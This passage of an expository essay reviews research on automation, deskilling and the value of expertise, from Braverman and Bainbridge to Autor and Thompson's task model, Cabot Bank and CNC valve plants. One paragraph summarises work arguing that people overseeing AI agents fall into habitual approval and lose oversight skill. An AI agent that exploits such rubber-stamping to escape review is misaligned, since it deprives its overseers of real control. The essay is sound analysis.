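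Braverman and Bainbridge both describe deskilling, but in Braverman's account the job itself requires less skill, so the employer can hire someone cheaper to run the machine. Bainbridge's operator loses skills that the job still demands a few times a year. Because the two jobs look much the same on an ordinary day, an employer who judges the control room by its ordinary days will pay and train its staff too little for the rare occasions that require a great deal of skill.

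Bainbridge's own paper includes some evidence that automation can help people think. In one set of experiments, manual control worked better for a single simple task, but an autopilot worked better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less in abnormal flying conditions and more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Much of the argument also depends on time pressure, which is greater for an operator with a failing reactor than for a lawyer with doubts about a contract, who can usually reread it the next day.

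Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI agents face the same time pressure. An agent's plans, actions and results can pile up faster than anyone can review them, and users have to approve so many requests that approving becomes a habit. Experienced software developers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's irony to agents, arguing that the more people rely on agents, the less able they become to oversee them. Their position paper relies on other people's studies, and researchers have only begun to measure how much skill AI users lose.

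### Which technologies devalue expertise

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) reach some of Braverman's conclusions using ordinary economics in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. As in Autor's ride-hailing example, pay depends on how scarce the expertise is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while the controller's takes years to learn.

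Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Makes existing machines better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
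| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | Clip-on blood oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

The first two rows are uncertain because prices can fall. If every electrician installs twice as much cable and the price of installation falls by more than half, electricians earn less than before. The effect of automation depends on whether the automated task required expertise. Hollywood screenwriters accepted word processors, which saved them typing, but struck in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the skill that studios pay them for.

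Only technology that creates new tasks clearly makes workers' expertise more valuable, and even then the new work may not be skilled. Amazon added more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. These jobs paid little because people could learn them quickly. The economy could also gain judgment work without any of it going to the people who had lost their jobs. After 1980, automation mainly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial.

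Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three very different tools with the same goal for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 a year in the United States. The first directs an untrained person through each repair, so that person only has to observe and follow instructions. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for certified mechanics' skills, even if they needed more people to do the work. The second suggests tests and handles the paperwork but leaves the diagnosis to a trained mechanic, who can then attempt harder repairs. It also helps beginners catch up, which puts some experienced mechanics at a disadvantage. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field that has few experts so far, so hardly anyone loses out.

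Acemoglu and colleagues believe that companies are building too many tools that replace skilled workers' expertise. One reason is bargaining power. Suppose a skilled worker produces $120,000 a year and could earn only $60,000 elsewhere, but earns $100,000 because the firm depends on what this worker knows. A machine with an untrained operator produces $100,000 at a total cost of $60,000. Switching to the machine doubles the firm's profit from $20,000 to $40,000, but output falls by a sixth. Managers in conflict with a union have a further reason to make workers easier to replace. The US also taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software.

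The companies that develop AI have their own reasons to pursue automation. They already know how to sell it, and smaller firms build products that the big ones will buy. Many people in the field also see building machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal.

Some employers now train AI on recordings of their own experts' work. This training doesn't need written rules, so managers may be able to take over kinds of knowledge that Taylor couldn't.

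The buyer's intentions also matter. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, suggests products and techniques and checks the finished work. Amazon's Flex app monitors delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology. They don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the assistant to control workers.

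Acemoglu and colleagues' case that firms choose badly is more convincing as theory than as measurement. They admit that no authoritative estimates exist and rely on anecdotes and an informal reading of the market. In the abstract of the working-paper version, they are more cautious, writing only that these incentives "may lead to underinvestment" in tools that help workers. They are hopeful about such tools partly because AI is too unreliable to work alone, an argument that weakens as the systems improve.

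### Four separate claims

People who say that automation hollows out jobs may mean any of four things, and each can happen without the others.

- The expert tasks go. A translator may keep the same clients and the same hours but spend them tidying up machine translations that a less skilled person could tidy up as well. Nobody has redesigned the job.
- Employers redivide the work. A hospital could have one senior doctor write detailed rules for a whole department and hire less qualified staff to apply them. This needs no new technology, and the hospital as a whole may use as much judgment as before.
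- Workers' skill decays. A pilot who rarely flies by hand has the same license, duties and pay as before, and the job still requires the skill that the pilot is losing.
- Training stops. If AI does the research that a law firm used to give its junior lawyers, the partners may have better jobs than ever while nobody learns to replace them.

Some of these claims are in tension. If a machine has taken over an expert task for good, the employer loses nothing when workers forget how to do it. Forgetting is dangerous when workers may suddenly have to do the task again, as the pilot does. The remedies differ too, since simulator sessions would help the pilot but not hospital staff who are only allowed to follow the rules. The law firm's problem may be the hardest to notice, because its work could stay excellent until the partners retire.

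## The view that it depends on which tasks are removed

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States did fairly similar work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, kept running inventories and computed prices. Much of this work followed explicit rules, and over the next four decades computers took over a large part of both jobs. Anyone who looked only at how much of each job could be automated would have expected the two to fare about equally.

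Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, show how far apart they ended up. Pay here is per hour and adjusted for inflation.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The average American worker's pay rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so accounting clerks' pay rose only about a tenth relative to the average. Inventory clerks' pay fell by almost a third relative to the average.

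Autor and Thompson, both at MIT, attribute the difference to which tasks computers left for people. In accounting, computers took over simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problem-solving that requires training. Fewer people could do that work, so those who could do it earned more. In the stockroom, computers took over the work that had required training, such as flagging items whose price had fallen below the government support price, and left counting, stocking and weighing. Almost anyone could do those tasks, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

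On this view, whether automating a task is good or bad for workers depends on which job the task belongs to. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but a large part of an editorial assistant's expertise. Proofreading software saves the professor some time but makes the assistant easier to replace.

### A job that cannot be split

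Autor and Thompson's model places expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers can do every task at or below their own level and none above it, so an accountant could stock shelves but most shelf stackers couldn't do the accounts. An occupation combines tasks from different points on the scale, and each worker must do all the tasks that machines don't. A worker who can't do one of them produces nothing. The model takes these combinations as given, but business travel shows why they might exist. Professionals keep their own receipts because only the traveler knows what each expense was for.

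Every occupation also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items. Nearly any adult can do these without training, but they are hard to automate, and in the model machines never do them.

Let $\phi$ be the level of an occupation's most expert task. The occupation contains expert tasks at every level from 0 to $\phi$, plus an amount $\theta(1-\phi)$ of generic tasks, so the most expert occupations have the fewest generic tasks. Machines can do every expert task up to a level $I$, which rises as technology improves. Workers do best by spreading their time evenly over whatever is left. The share of their time that goes to expert tasks is therefore

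$$\frac{\phi - I}{(\phi - I) + \theta(1-\phi)}$$

until $I$ reaches $\phi$, when it becomes zero.

The next table applies this formula to a hypothetical occupation with $\phi = 0.8$, using $\theta = 1.5$ from Autor and Thompson's charts.

| Machines can do expert tasks up to | Time on all expert tasks | Time on the hardest ones (0.6 to 0.8) | Time on generic tasks | Expertise needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
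| 0 | 73% | 18% | 27% | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 57% | 29% | 43% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | None |

When machines advance from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of time workers spend on expert tasks falls from 57% to 40%. The job is as hard to enter as before because its most difficult task still needs a person. Pay rises because the machines make each worker more productive and nobody new qualifies for the work. When machines take over the last expert task, the entry requirement disappears, newcomers arrive, and pay drops to the level of every other job with no expert tasks left.

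For most of this process, then, workers' pay keeps rising while their job contains less and less expert work. If the expert tasks are the ones that call for judgment, a survey of required qualifications would show no change, while a time diary would show workers spending less time on judgment. Like Bainbridge's control-room operator, the worker eventually needs the full skill for only a small part of the week.

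The same numbers can be read more hopefully. The share of time spent on the hardest tasks more than doubles, from 18% to 40%, before it collapses. Tasks of middling difficulty disappear first, and the freed hours go partly to the hardest tasks and partly to work that anyone could do. Whether the worker then does more judgment work depends on whether the judgment was in the middling tasks or the hardest ones.

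These calculations assume that machines take over the easiest tasks first, but the general model allows any order, and the order matters. Suppose machines take over a quarter of the occupation's expert tasks. The worker then spends 67% of the time on expert tasks, whether machines take the easiest quarter or the hardest. But the expertise needed to enter the occupation stays at 0.8 if the easiest tasks go and drops to 0.6 if the hardest go. The two cases can't be told apart by time use alone, even though removing the easiest tasks protects the worker's pay and removing the hardest lets in competitors.

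In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson reject the common belief that automation used to move predictably from low-skill to high-skill work. Since AI doesn't depend on written rules, it doesn't have to start with a job's easy tasks. We would need data on how people use AI to tell whether it starts with the easy tasks or the hard ones.

The effect of automation can also change direction within one job. Amazon's inventory systems took over much of the thinking in warehouse work, and one undercover worker said in 2013 that "we don't think for ourselves". Amazon now plans to have robots do the work of more than half a million warehouse jobs. Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to require more expertise, since this time the machines would be taking over physical tasks.

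### Rare words as a measure of expertise

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to score how much expertise thousands of tasks require, without relying on anyone's opinion of each task. People in a trade develop short, precise terms for things they discuss often and outsiders rarely discuss. Two economists at a conference will say "elasticity" immediately, but if they meet on an airplane, they will use everyday language until they learn they share a profession.

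A word therefore counts as expert if it is uncommon and appears mostly in one field. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so it is weak evidence of what the speaker knows. The frequencies come from a guide to the texts that American students read. A task's score is the average for the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Autor and Thompson express the scores in standard deviations (SD) across occupations in 1980.

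Among occupations whose workers had similar education, an expertise score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 14% higher pay in 1980 and 17% higher pay in 2018.

Some individual scores are odd. In lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) list "makes beds" at −10.9 and an air traffic controller's task of monitoring aircraft at 4.2, which seems right, but they list singing "a cappella or with musical accompaniment" at 11.3. The word "mop" looks like an expert term because it seldom appears in school texts. Autor and Thompson limit such errors by capping the scores of 3,000 words that fourth graders know.

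A more serious problem for studying judgment is that people describe it in ordinary words. Managers and executives are the only one of twelve broad groups in which higher-scoring occupations pay less. Autor and Thompson attribute this to vague descriptions such as "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency". Their slides quote a worker from a 2008 survey who described a job as "I sit all day and make decisions", which contains no rare words. The measure probably captures technical knowledge much better than the authority or ability to decide.

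That survey partly addresses the doubts about word counts. Workers described their own duties in it, so the wording doesn't depend on government officials. Among 1,295 workers, those who used more expert language earned slightly more than others in the same detailed occupation, though the difference was only borderline significant after accounting for education and experience.

The model and the data also treat expertise differently. In the model, pay depends on the most expert task in a job, but the data record the average expertise of its tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this difference in a footnote. In the illustration above, if generic tasks count as zero, the average expertise of the remaining tasks falls from 0.34 to 0.28 as machines advance from 0.4 to 0.6. The data would therefore record the job as becoming less expert, even though its entry requirement stays the same and its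 pay rises.

### What jobs lost and gained

To find out which tasks each occupation had lost and gained, Autor and Thompson compared the Labor Department's job descriptions from 1977 with O\*NET's from 2018, in 303 occupations that cover nearly all US civilian employment. The two sources rarely use the same wording, so they used software to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for tasks with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They chose the cutoff for a close match after checking 600 possible matches by hand.

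File clerks lost 13% of their tasks between the two dates. The lost tasks scored −1.55 on average, compared with 0.22 for the occupation, so losing them raised the average by 0.23 SD. New tasks made up 5% of the 2018 job and scored −4.79, which lowered the average by 0.28 SD and slightly more than offset the increase.

The same example shows a weakness in the method. One of the lost tasks was entering data on punched cards with a keypunch, and one of the new ones was entering data into a computer system. Most people would call that one task with new equipment. Dispatchers lost expertise partly because nobody needed them to reroute telegraph messages through submarine cables any more. That happened because a whole technology became obsolete, not because a machine took over part of their job. The method can't distinguish either case from automation, or detect when an employer simply gave a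 task to somebody else.

Autor and Thompson then estimated how these changes related to pay and employment, comparing occupations within the same broad group. The table gives their results for an occupation relative to others over a decade.

| Change in the occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Required expertise rises by 0.1 SD | Up about 1.8% | Down about 5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | Up about 3.3% | Up about 14% |

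The theory predicts that employment and pay both rise in an occupation that gains tasks, as they would if demand for its work had increased. If an occupation becomes more expert, its pay rises but its employment falls, as would happen if the supply of qualified workers had fallen. This second prediction distinguishes the theory from standard task models, in which pay and employment move together.

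Autor and Thompson analyzed lost and added tasks separately. As expected, losing easy tasks and gaining expert ones were each associated with higher pay. For employment, only changes in expertise from removed tasks had a reliable effect.

The effects are real but modest. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. Changes in tasks raised the average American job's expertise score by less than 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Scores for clerical and administrative jobs rose fastest, at about 0.03 standard deviations. Across the whole economy, gains and losses in expertise nearly offset each other, at least as measured by vocabulary.

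### Testing the theory on routine tasks

A link between expertise and pay could have some other cause, so Autor and Thompson looked for changes that computers had probably brought about. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, classify every task as abstract, routine or manual, and agreed with 89 of the 100 classifications they checked. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 but two-thirds of the tasks that jobs had lost by 2018. Of the new tasks, 77% were abstract. Weighted by the number of people doing them, abstract tasks rose from 37% to 49% of the total.

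This is some of the paper's best support for the idea that people move up to more judgment work, although it counts tasks and not hours. But abstract tasks also made up 44% of the lost tasks, weighted by employment, which is nearly as large a share as routine tasks.

Autor and Thompson next calculated how much each occupation's required expertise would have changed if it had lost every routine task it had in 1977. The calculation uses only the job's initial tasks, and it predicted what happened later. Required expertise and relative pay fell where routine tasks had been the harder part of the job, and rose where they had been the easier part. This helps explain the old puzzle of why pay often didn't fall along with employment in routine occupations after 1980.

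The test comes closer to showing cause than the earlier comparisons, but it isn't an experiment. *Beyond Job Displacement* notes that routine tasks were often the most expert ones in repetitive assembly work and basic clerical jobs. Such factory jobs also faced foreign competition and weakening unions. Comparing occupations only within broad groups removes some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

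The employment results are also less secure than the pay results. Across 300 occupations, predicted changes in expertise had no significant relationship with employment. A strong relationship in the expected direction appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, some textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines.

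There is a reasonable case for dropping jobs that were fully automated, because the theory assumes that every job includes some tasks that machines can't do. A telephone exchange that connects its own calls, for example, needs no operators. But the theory then describes only jobs that survive. It doesn't cover workers who lose their whole job instead of getting a better or worse version of it. In the conclusion of the published paper, Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

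### Falling demand

There may be a simpler explanation for what happened to the accounting clerks. Businesses need only so much bookkeeping, so once software let one clerk do the work of two, they may have needed fewer clerks, however many people were qualified. Autor and Thompson accept this as plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that customers always respond to cheaper services by buying much more.

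The model also can't explain the whole decline. In the model, employment in an occupation that keeps some expert tasks stays constant and shrinks only relative to occupations that anyone can now enter. But the number of accounting clerk jobs fell by half a million, so something else must have contributed.

One reply is that weaker demand normally lowers pay as well as employment, and these clerks' pay rose. That is a good argument unless the least skilled clerks left first, as may have happened with travel agents. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in what an occupation pays from changes in who works in it. They think both mattered, but their data weren't precise enough to measure how much each did.

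The average clerk's job may involve more judgment after automation because clerks moved from filing to solving problems, or because the clerks who already solved problems stayed and the others left. Automation gives individual clerks better work only in the first case.

Demand also complicates the opposite case. Taxi driving came to need less expertise, as in Autor's ride-hailing example, and in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* Thompson attributes this to satellite navigation. According to the slides, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs roughly tripled between 2000 and 2018, while their relative pay fell by 5%. If easier entry were the only change, that many new drivers should have lowered pay by much more. Passengers must have wanted many more rides, probably in part because ride-hailing apps made it far easier to find a car.

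### When employers can split a job

Autor and Thompson's results also depend on employers keeping the remaining tasks together. In the illustration, an employer that can separate the expert tasks from the generic ones doesn't have to hire people who spend 60% of their time on work that anyone could do. It could instead hire two experts and three generic workers, the kind of division that Braverman described.

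Splitting the job saves money only if Babbage's saving is larger than the cost of the extra time that hand-offs take. Suppose an employee does 16 hours a week of expert work at $40 an hour, plus 24 hours of generic work that someone else would do for $20 an hour.

| | One job | Two jobs, including hand-offs | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with six hours of hand-offs | $1,600 | $1,480 | Two jobs |
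| A machine takes half the generic work | $1,120 | $1,240 | One job |
| Software also cuts hand-offs to two hours | $1,120 | $1,000 | Two jobs |

Each hour of hand-offs costs $60 because it takes up both people's time. AI makes it cheaper to keep the job whole, since the expert spends fewer expensive hours on generic work. Shorter hand-offs then make it cheaper to split the job again. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, AI has both effects, and whether jobs are kept whole or split depends on how much skill and time it removes from the tasks compared with how much coordination is left.

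Expert work takes 16 hours in every row. If all the work is one job, expert work makes up 57% of a 28-hour week after the machine arrives. If the work is split into two jobs, one person does only expert work and the other does none.

According to Gans, a machine with a standard interface tends to lead employers to split a job, because anyone can operate it. A machine that works well only with the knowledge of the person already doing the job tends to lead them to widen it, except at the top of the hierarchy. AI can also change how employers combine tasks without doing any of the tasks itself, by reducing the information lost when one person takes over from another. A tool that summarizes a patient's history for the next nurse might do this.

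Gans also finds that gradual technological change can lead employers to change the content of jobs substantially even when doing so saves them very little. This implies that an employer who preferred to keep a job whole would often lose little by doing so. The exceptions are standard machines and changes in the number of separate jobs, which lead to sudden reorganizations.

Like Autor and Thompson, Gans finds that pay follows the most expert task in a job as long as the price of expertise doesn't change, so the two theories fit together fairly well. Garicano and colleagues write that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and they call a bundle of tasks strong when separating them costs a lot. The result depends on which tasks the machine takes if the bundle is strong, but the employer's choice about how to combine the remaining tasks can matter more if it is weak.

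There is much more theory than evidence on this point. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that there is limited direct evidence of how AI is changing the bundles of tasks within real projects. Autor and Thompson's data, which cover occupations, can't fill this gap because they don't show how employers divided the work among the people in each occupation.

### Workers with different strengths

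Autor and Thompson's model assumes that everyone who qualifies for a job is equally good at it. In practice, colleagues differ in ability, so automating document review could help one lawyer and harm another in the same firm.

Freund and Mann (2025) model this possibility in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. They keep the assumption that each worker must do all the tasks in a job that machines don't do, but they replace the single scale of expertise with a separate skill level for each kind of task. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend proportionately more time on all the others. Freund and Mann call this job transformation.

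Suppose two lawyers each divide their time equally between documents and clients. One has a skill of 2 with documents and 1 with clients, and the other has the reverse. If pay equals the geometric average of the two skills, both earn about 1.4 ($\sqrt{2 \times 1}$). If software then takes over the documents and both spend all their time with clients, the first lawyer's pay falls to 1 and the second's rises to 2, leaving aside any gain the software brings to both. A single scale of expertise would miss this difference because it would rate the two lawyers equally at the start.

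Estimating such a model is difficult because nobody observes people's skill at each task. Freund and Mann infer it from career histories in a long-running US survey. They group about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and use a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. Only 2% of occupations spend more than half their time on a single category, which supports the assumption that most jobs are bundles of tasks. If economists write and code while software engineers only code, Freund and Mann can infer a person's coding skill from their earnings as an engineer, and then their writing skill from their earnings as an economist.

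Freund and Mann use these estimates to project what would happen if language models took over the tasks that seem most exposed, mainly information processing. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but much of the rise comes from changes in who works there. People who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information leave for their next-best occupation and earn much less. People who are better with customers or at coordinating others stay, spend more time on what they do well, and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who had avoided these jobs because they were bad at the tasks the software now does.

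The version of the model that produced these projections holds fixed the prices of what each occupation produces, though Freund and Mann have since developed one that covers the whole economy. The projections also assume that workers spend their freed hours on the rest of the job. Still, they show changes that occupational averages hide. After software takes over a claims office's paperwork, its staff may spend more time on difficult conversations and be paid better for it, but the clerks who were best at the old job may be the ones who left.

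## What earlier waves of automation did to jobs

Steam engines, check scanners and computer-controlled machine tools took over tasks long before language models did. In a few cases, the records are detailed enough to compare the work before and after automation and to see how employers divided up the remaining tasks.

### The same shoes, by hand and by machine

In 1894 Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected labor. Wright's agents visited modern factories and listed every operation used to make a precisely defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. Then they looked for people who made the same product by hand, or who once had. For each operation they recorded the worker's occupation, tools, power source and time. The 1899 report covered 672 products, and Wright thought it impossible to add up the results.

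More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the tables and added them up. The shoemaker's work consisted of 72 tasks and the factory's of 173, 80 of which used steam power. Some of the shoemaker's tasks had disappeared. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes a pair carving wooden forms to fit each customer's feet, while the factory bought standard forms. Other tasks had multiplied. Selecting and sorting leather, for example, went from one task to eight.

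Across 610 manufactured products, machine methods cut the total working time to about a seventh. Only about 4% of hand tasks disappeared, and two-thirds had a single counterpart in the factory, often with a power source added. But a third of the factories' tasks were new, though they took up only 16% of the time. About a fifth of these new tasks, or roughly one in fifteen of all factory tasks, were supervision, inspection and packing. Atack and colleagues explain that factories needed this work because no single worker was responsible for the finished product. A shoemaker presumably checked each pair while making it, but dividing the work made checking a separate job.

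In *De-skilling*, the same three economists (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) used job titles to sort workers by skill level in 4,398 operations that appeared in both the hand and the machine version of a product. Under the census classification they used, skilled manual work requires long training and "a degree of judgment", so their measure is closer to judgment than most measures of skill. Skilled manual workers accounted for 43% of the time in the average hand operation and 12% in the average factory operation. Semi-skilled operatives' share rose from 51% to 83%. In about 36% of operations, less skilled workers took over work from more skilled ones.

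Machinery can't be the whole explanation, because skilled workers also lost much of the work that still had no power source.

| Operations in the factory | Number | Skilled manual workers' share, by hand | Skilled manual workers' share, in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steam or water power | 2,432 | 44% | 8% |
| Without | 1,966 | 42% | 18% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the machines, since factory owners chose which operations to mechanize. To get around this problem, Atack and colleagues used the verbs that begin most descriptions in the report, such as "cutting" or "overseeing". A team member who knew the history of technology sorted these verbs, without looking at the report, by whether the activity could have been mechanized by the end of the nineteenth century. The team then compared operations by whether mechanization was feasible instead of whether owners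 had chosen it. They estimate that mechanizing an operation made it about 10 percentage points more likely that less skilled workers would take it over. This effect accounts for 16% of the deskilling in the sample.

Division of labor accounts for much more. The average worker in the hand shops did 49% of the operations that went into a product, compared with 9% in the factories. This difference accounts for about 46% of the deskilling. When the calculation includes both this difference and the scale of production, machinery's share falls to 8%.

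The 46% is a correlation, as Atack and colleagues say, and the effects of steam power and the division of labor are hard to separate. Steam power encouraged factories to divide work more finely, so a calculation that holds the division of labor constant leaves out anything machines did by that route. Still, the division of labor was growing well before steam power became widespread, largely because better transportation gave producers bigger markets. Braverman also described employers dividing work first and then mechanizing it.

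The sample probably overstates how much skill manufacturing lost. Wright deliberately compared the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned methods, and for about three-quarters of the products the agents had to find people who had once done the work by hand. The skill comparison also covers only tasks that existed in both hand and machine production, so it leaves out new tasks, including the work of foremen, inspectors and steam engineers. It includes almost no office workers. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that less skilled people took over the old tasks, but it doesn't show whether a whole factory used less judgment than the shops it replaced.

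It also shows little about individual careers. The factory operative was usually a different person from the artisan, often someone who could learn one or two tasks quickly on the job. Blacksmiths who had made rakes and plows lost that business to specialized factories. Some switched to repairs, and others closed their shops.

### Two floors of one bank

The clearest case of one technology producing opposite results comes from a large American bank in the 1990s. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied it in *Upstairs, Downstairs* under the pseudonym "Cabot Bank". They did 25 interviews over 15 months, watched people work for about ten hours in each of two departments, and obtained the managers' records of pay and productivity.

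The downstairs department processed 2.8 million paper checks a day. A proof machine operator removed the staples, typed in each amount, added them up and compared the total with the customer's deposit slip. If the figures didn't match, the operator looked for the mistake. The upstairs department handled the checks that caused problems, about 3% of them, such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests and signatures to verify. There each clerk dealt with one type of problem, and a check might pass through three or four levels before it reached someone who could make a final decision. One manager said that people "checked their brains at the door".

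In 1994 the bank began photographing every check digitally. Software read the amounts, and staff on both floors could call up any check on a screen instead of searching for the paper one. Managers also redesigned the jobs on both floors, starting upstairs before the new system was in use.

| | Downstairs: deposits | Upstairs: problem checks |
|---|---|---|
| Job before | One operator did every step | Each clerk handled one type of problem |
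| Jobs after | Separate jobs for removing staples, typing amounts and finding errors | Each clerk handled every problem on a set of accounts |
| Workers needed | From 67 to 53 per million checks | From 650 to 470 per 65,000 problems |
| Hourly pay, in 1998 dollars | From $10.03 to between $9.51 and about $13.50 | From $10.64 to $13.50 on average |

Part of the explanation is how closely the remaining tasks were connected. Downstairs, knowing that a check had a staple in it didn't help anyone work out why a deposit failed to add up. Autor and colleagues suspect that one operator had done everything mainly because passing paper between desks was slow. Once that delay disappeared, it made sense to hire different people for each step, and the best typists earned more than the people who found the errors.

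The problems upstairs were connected. Customers who were short of cash sometimes wrote several checks and then asked the bank to stop them. The same check could reach one clerk as a stopped payment, another as an overdraft and a third as a signature to verify. Nobody in the department could see the whole case, and the bank sometimes charged the customer two fees by mistake. A clerk responsible for the account could see the stop request and expect a false overdraft to follow. In the terms used by Garicano and colleagues, the upstairs tasks formed a strong bundle, unlike the weak bundle downstairs.

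The managers' intentions differed too. Downstairs, managers followed a standard template from the company that sold the equipment, and regulations that required the bank to return paper checks limited what they could change. The vice-president in charge upstairs wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers there asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer. The technology didn't require this design, and some banks that installed the same kind of system kept their narrow jobs, though Autor and colleagues suspected that the broader design would do better in the long run.

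About two-thirds of the upstairs savings came from reorganizing the work, before the scanners arrived. Dividing the work by customer cut the number of clerks needed from 650 to 530 while the department still used paper, and imaging cut it by another 60. Managers could have reorganized in the 1980s but said they had been too busy absorbing other banks. Autor and colleagues think the case for reorganizing may have become compelling only because imaging was coming, in which case the technology was partly responsible for the earlier savings too.

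The share of upstairs clerks in positions that involved independent work, initiative or supervision rose from a fifth in 1993 to 35% in 1998. But 470 clerks handled 65,000 problems a day, or about 138 each, which left about three and a half minutes per problem in an eight-hour shift. The clerks could now decide more for themselves, but most of those decisions must have been quick. The pay figures also slightly overstate the change, because the $10.64 covers only the lower-ranking 80% of the earlier staff.

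Downstairs, finding errors had been part of all 67 jobs, but it became the only task in 22 of them. Error-finders therefore did much more problem-solving than proof operators had, and the other workers did almost none. Most proof operators managed the move to the error-finding job after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support.

The bank didn't lay anyone off upstairs, since 30% of the clerks left each year anyway. The better jobs went partly to the clerks who stayed, after 80 hours of retraining, and partly to new recruits. The bank began asking applicants how they had solved problems in the past, which favored college graduates. About 180 positions disappeared, almost all of them held by high school graduates.

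### Machine tools that need fewer setups

Automation took over part of the most skilled work in valve manufacturing, whereas at Cabot Bank it took over reading and carrying. Plants now cut most valves on computer numerically controlled (CNC) machines, which follow coded instructions. Before each batch, an operator has to program the machine, fit the right cutting tools, make a test piece and correct any errors. At one plant, this setup took a median of 495 minutes, while a typical run took 46.

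*How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007) is a study of US valve plants. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw visited five plants, then surveyed 212 plants by telephone, about half of all those in the US with more than 20 employees. Managers compared their plants in 2002 with how they had been in 1997. Newer computer-controlled (CNC) machines were easier to program, and one could do the work of several older ones. One plant needed seven machines to make a typical product in 1980 and two in 2002.

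In theory, this could have raised or lowered the demand for skill. If setup takes half as long, a plant needs half as many skilled hours to make the same number of batches, but it needs as many as before if faster setups lead it to make twice as many batches. Plants that bought new CNC machines were more likely than others to move from standard catalog products toward custom orders, which come in smaller batches and need more setups. Like the workers in the forty-hour example who took on twice the cases, these plants used at least some of the saved time for more skilled work.

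Managers at most plants said that operators' skills in mathematics, computing, programming, problem-solving and engineering had become more important. Plants with new CNC machines were more likely to report this for every skill except mathematics. They were also more likely to have started technical training, problem-solving teams and regular shop-floor meetings. Most plants asked for just a high school diploma and only about one in twenty required an apprenticeship, so employers didn't need college graduates to get these skills. Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues (2009), in *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies*, found the same changes in operators' skills and work practices in British valve plants.

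These results are hard to reconcile with Braverman's account of computer-controlled cutting, in which programming moved skill from the shop to the office. Changes in the equipment may partly explain the difference. Programmers working elsewhere prepared the tapes for the earliest CNC machines, while newer controllers use simpler programs that operators can set up and correct at the machine.

However, plants that bought new CNC machines added an average of one CNC operator and lost 14 other production workers. Bartel and colleagues interpret this as new machines replacing routine machining skill while demand for problem-solvers held up. The average job left on the shop floor became more skilled, but part of that change would have come simply from routine jobs disappearing, as may have happened with the travel agents.

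The evidence that new machines raised the demand for skills is weaker than the evidence that they sped up production. Machines cut times only at the stage where plants used them. Automatic inspection sensors, for example, shortened inspection but not setup, as we would expect if the machines were responsible. For skills, the survey has only managers' opinions of which ones became more important. Competition may also have raised the demand for skills, because standard valve production was moving to countries with lower wages, and plants that wanted to survive on custom orders had a reason to look for better machines and better operators at the same time.

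### Whole economies

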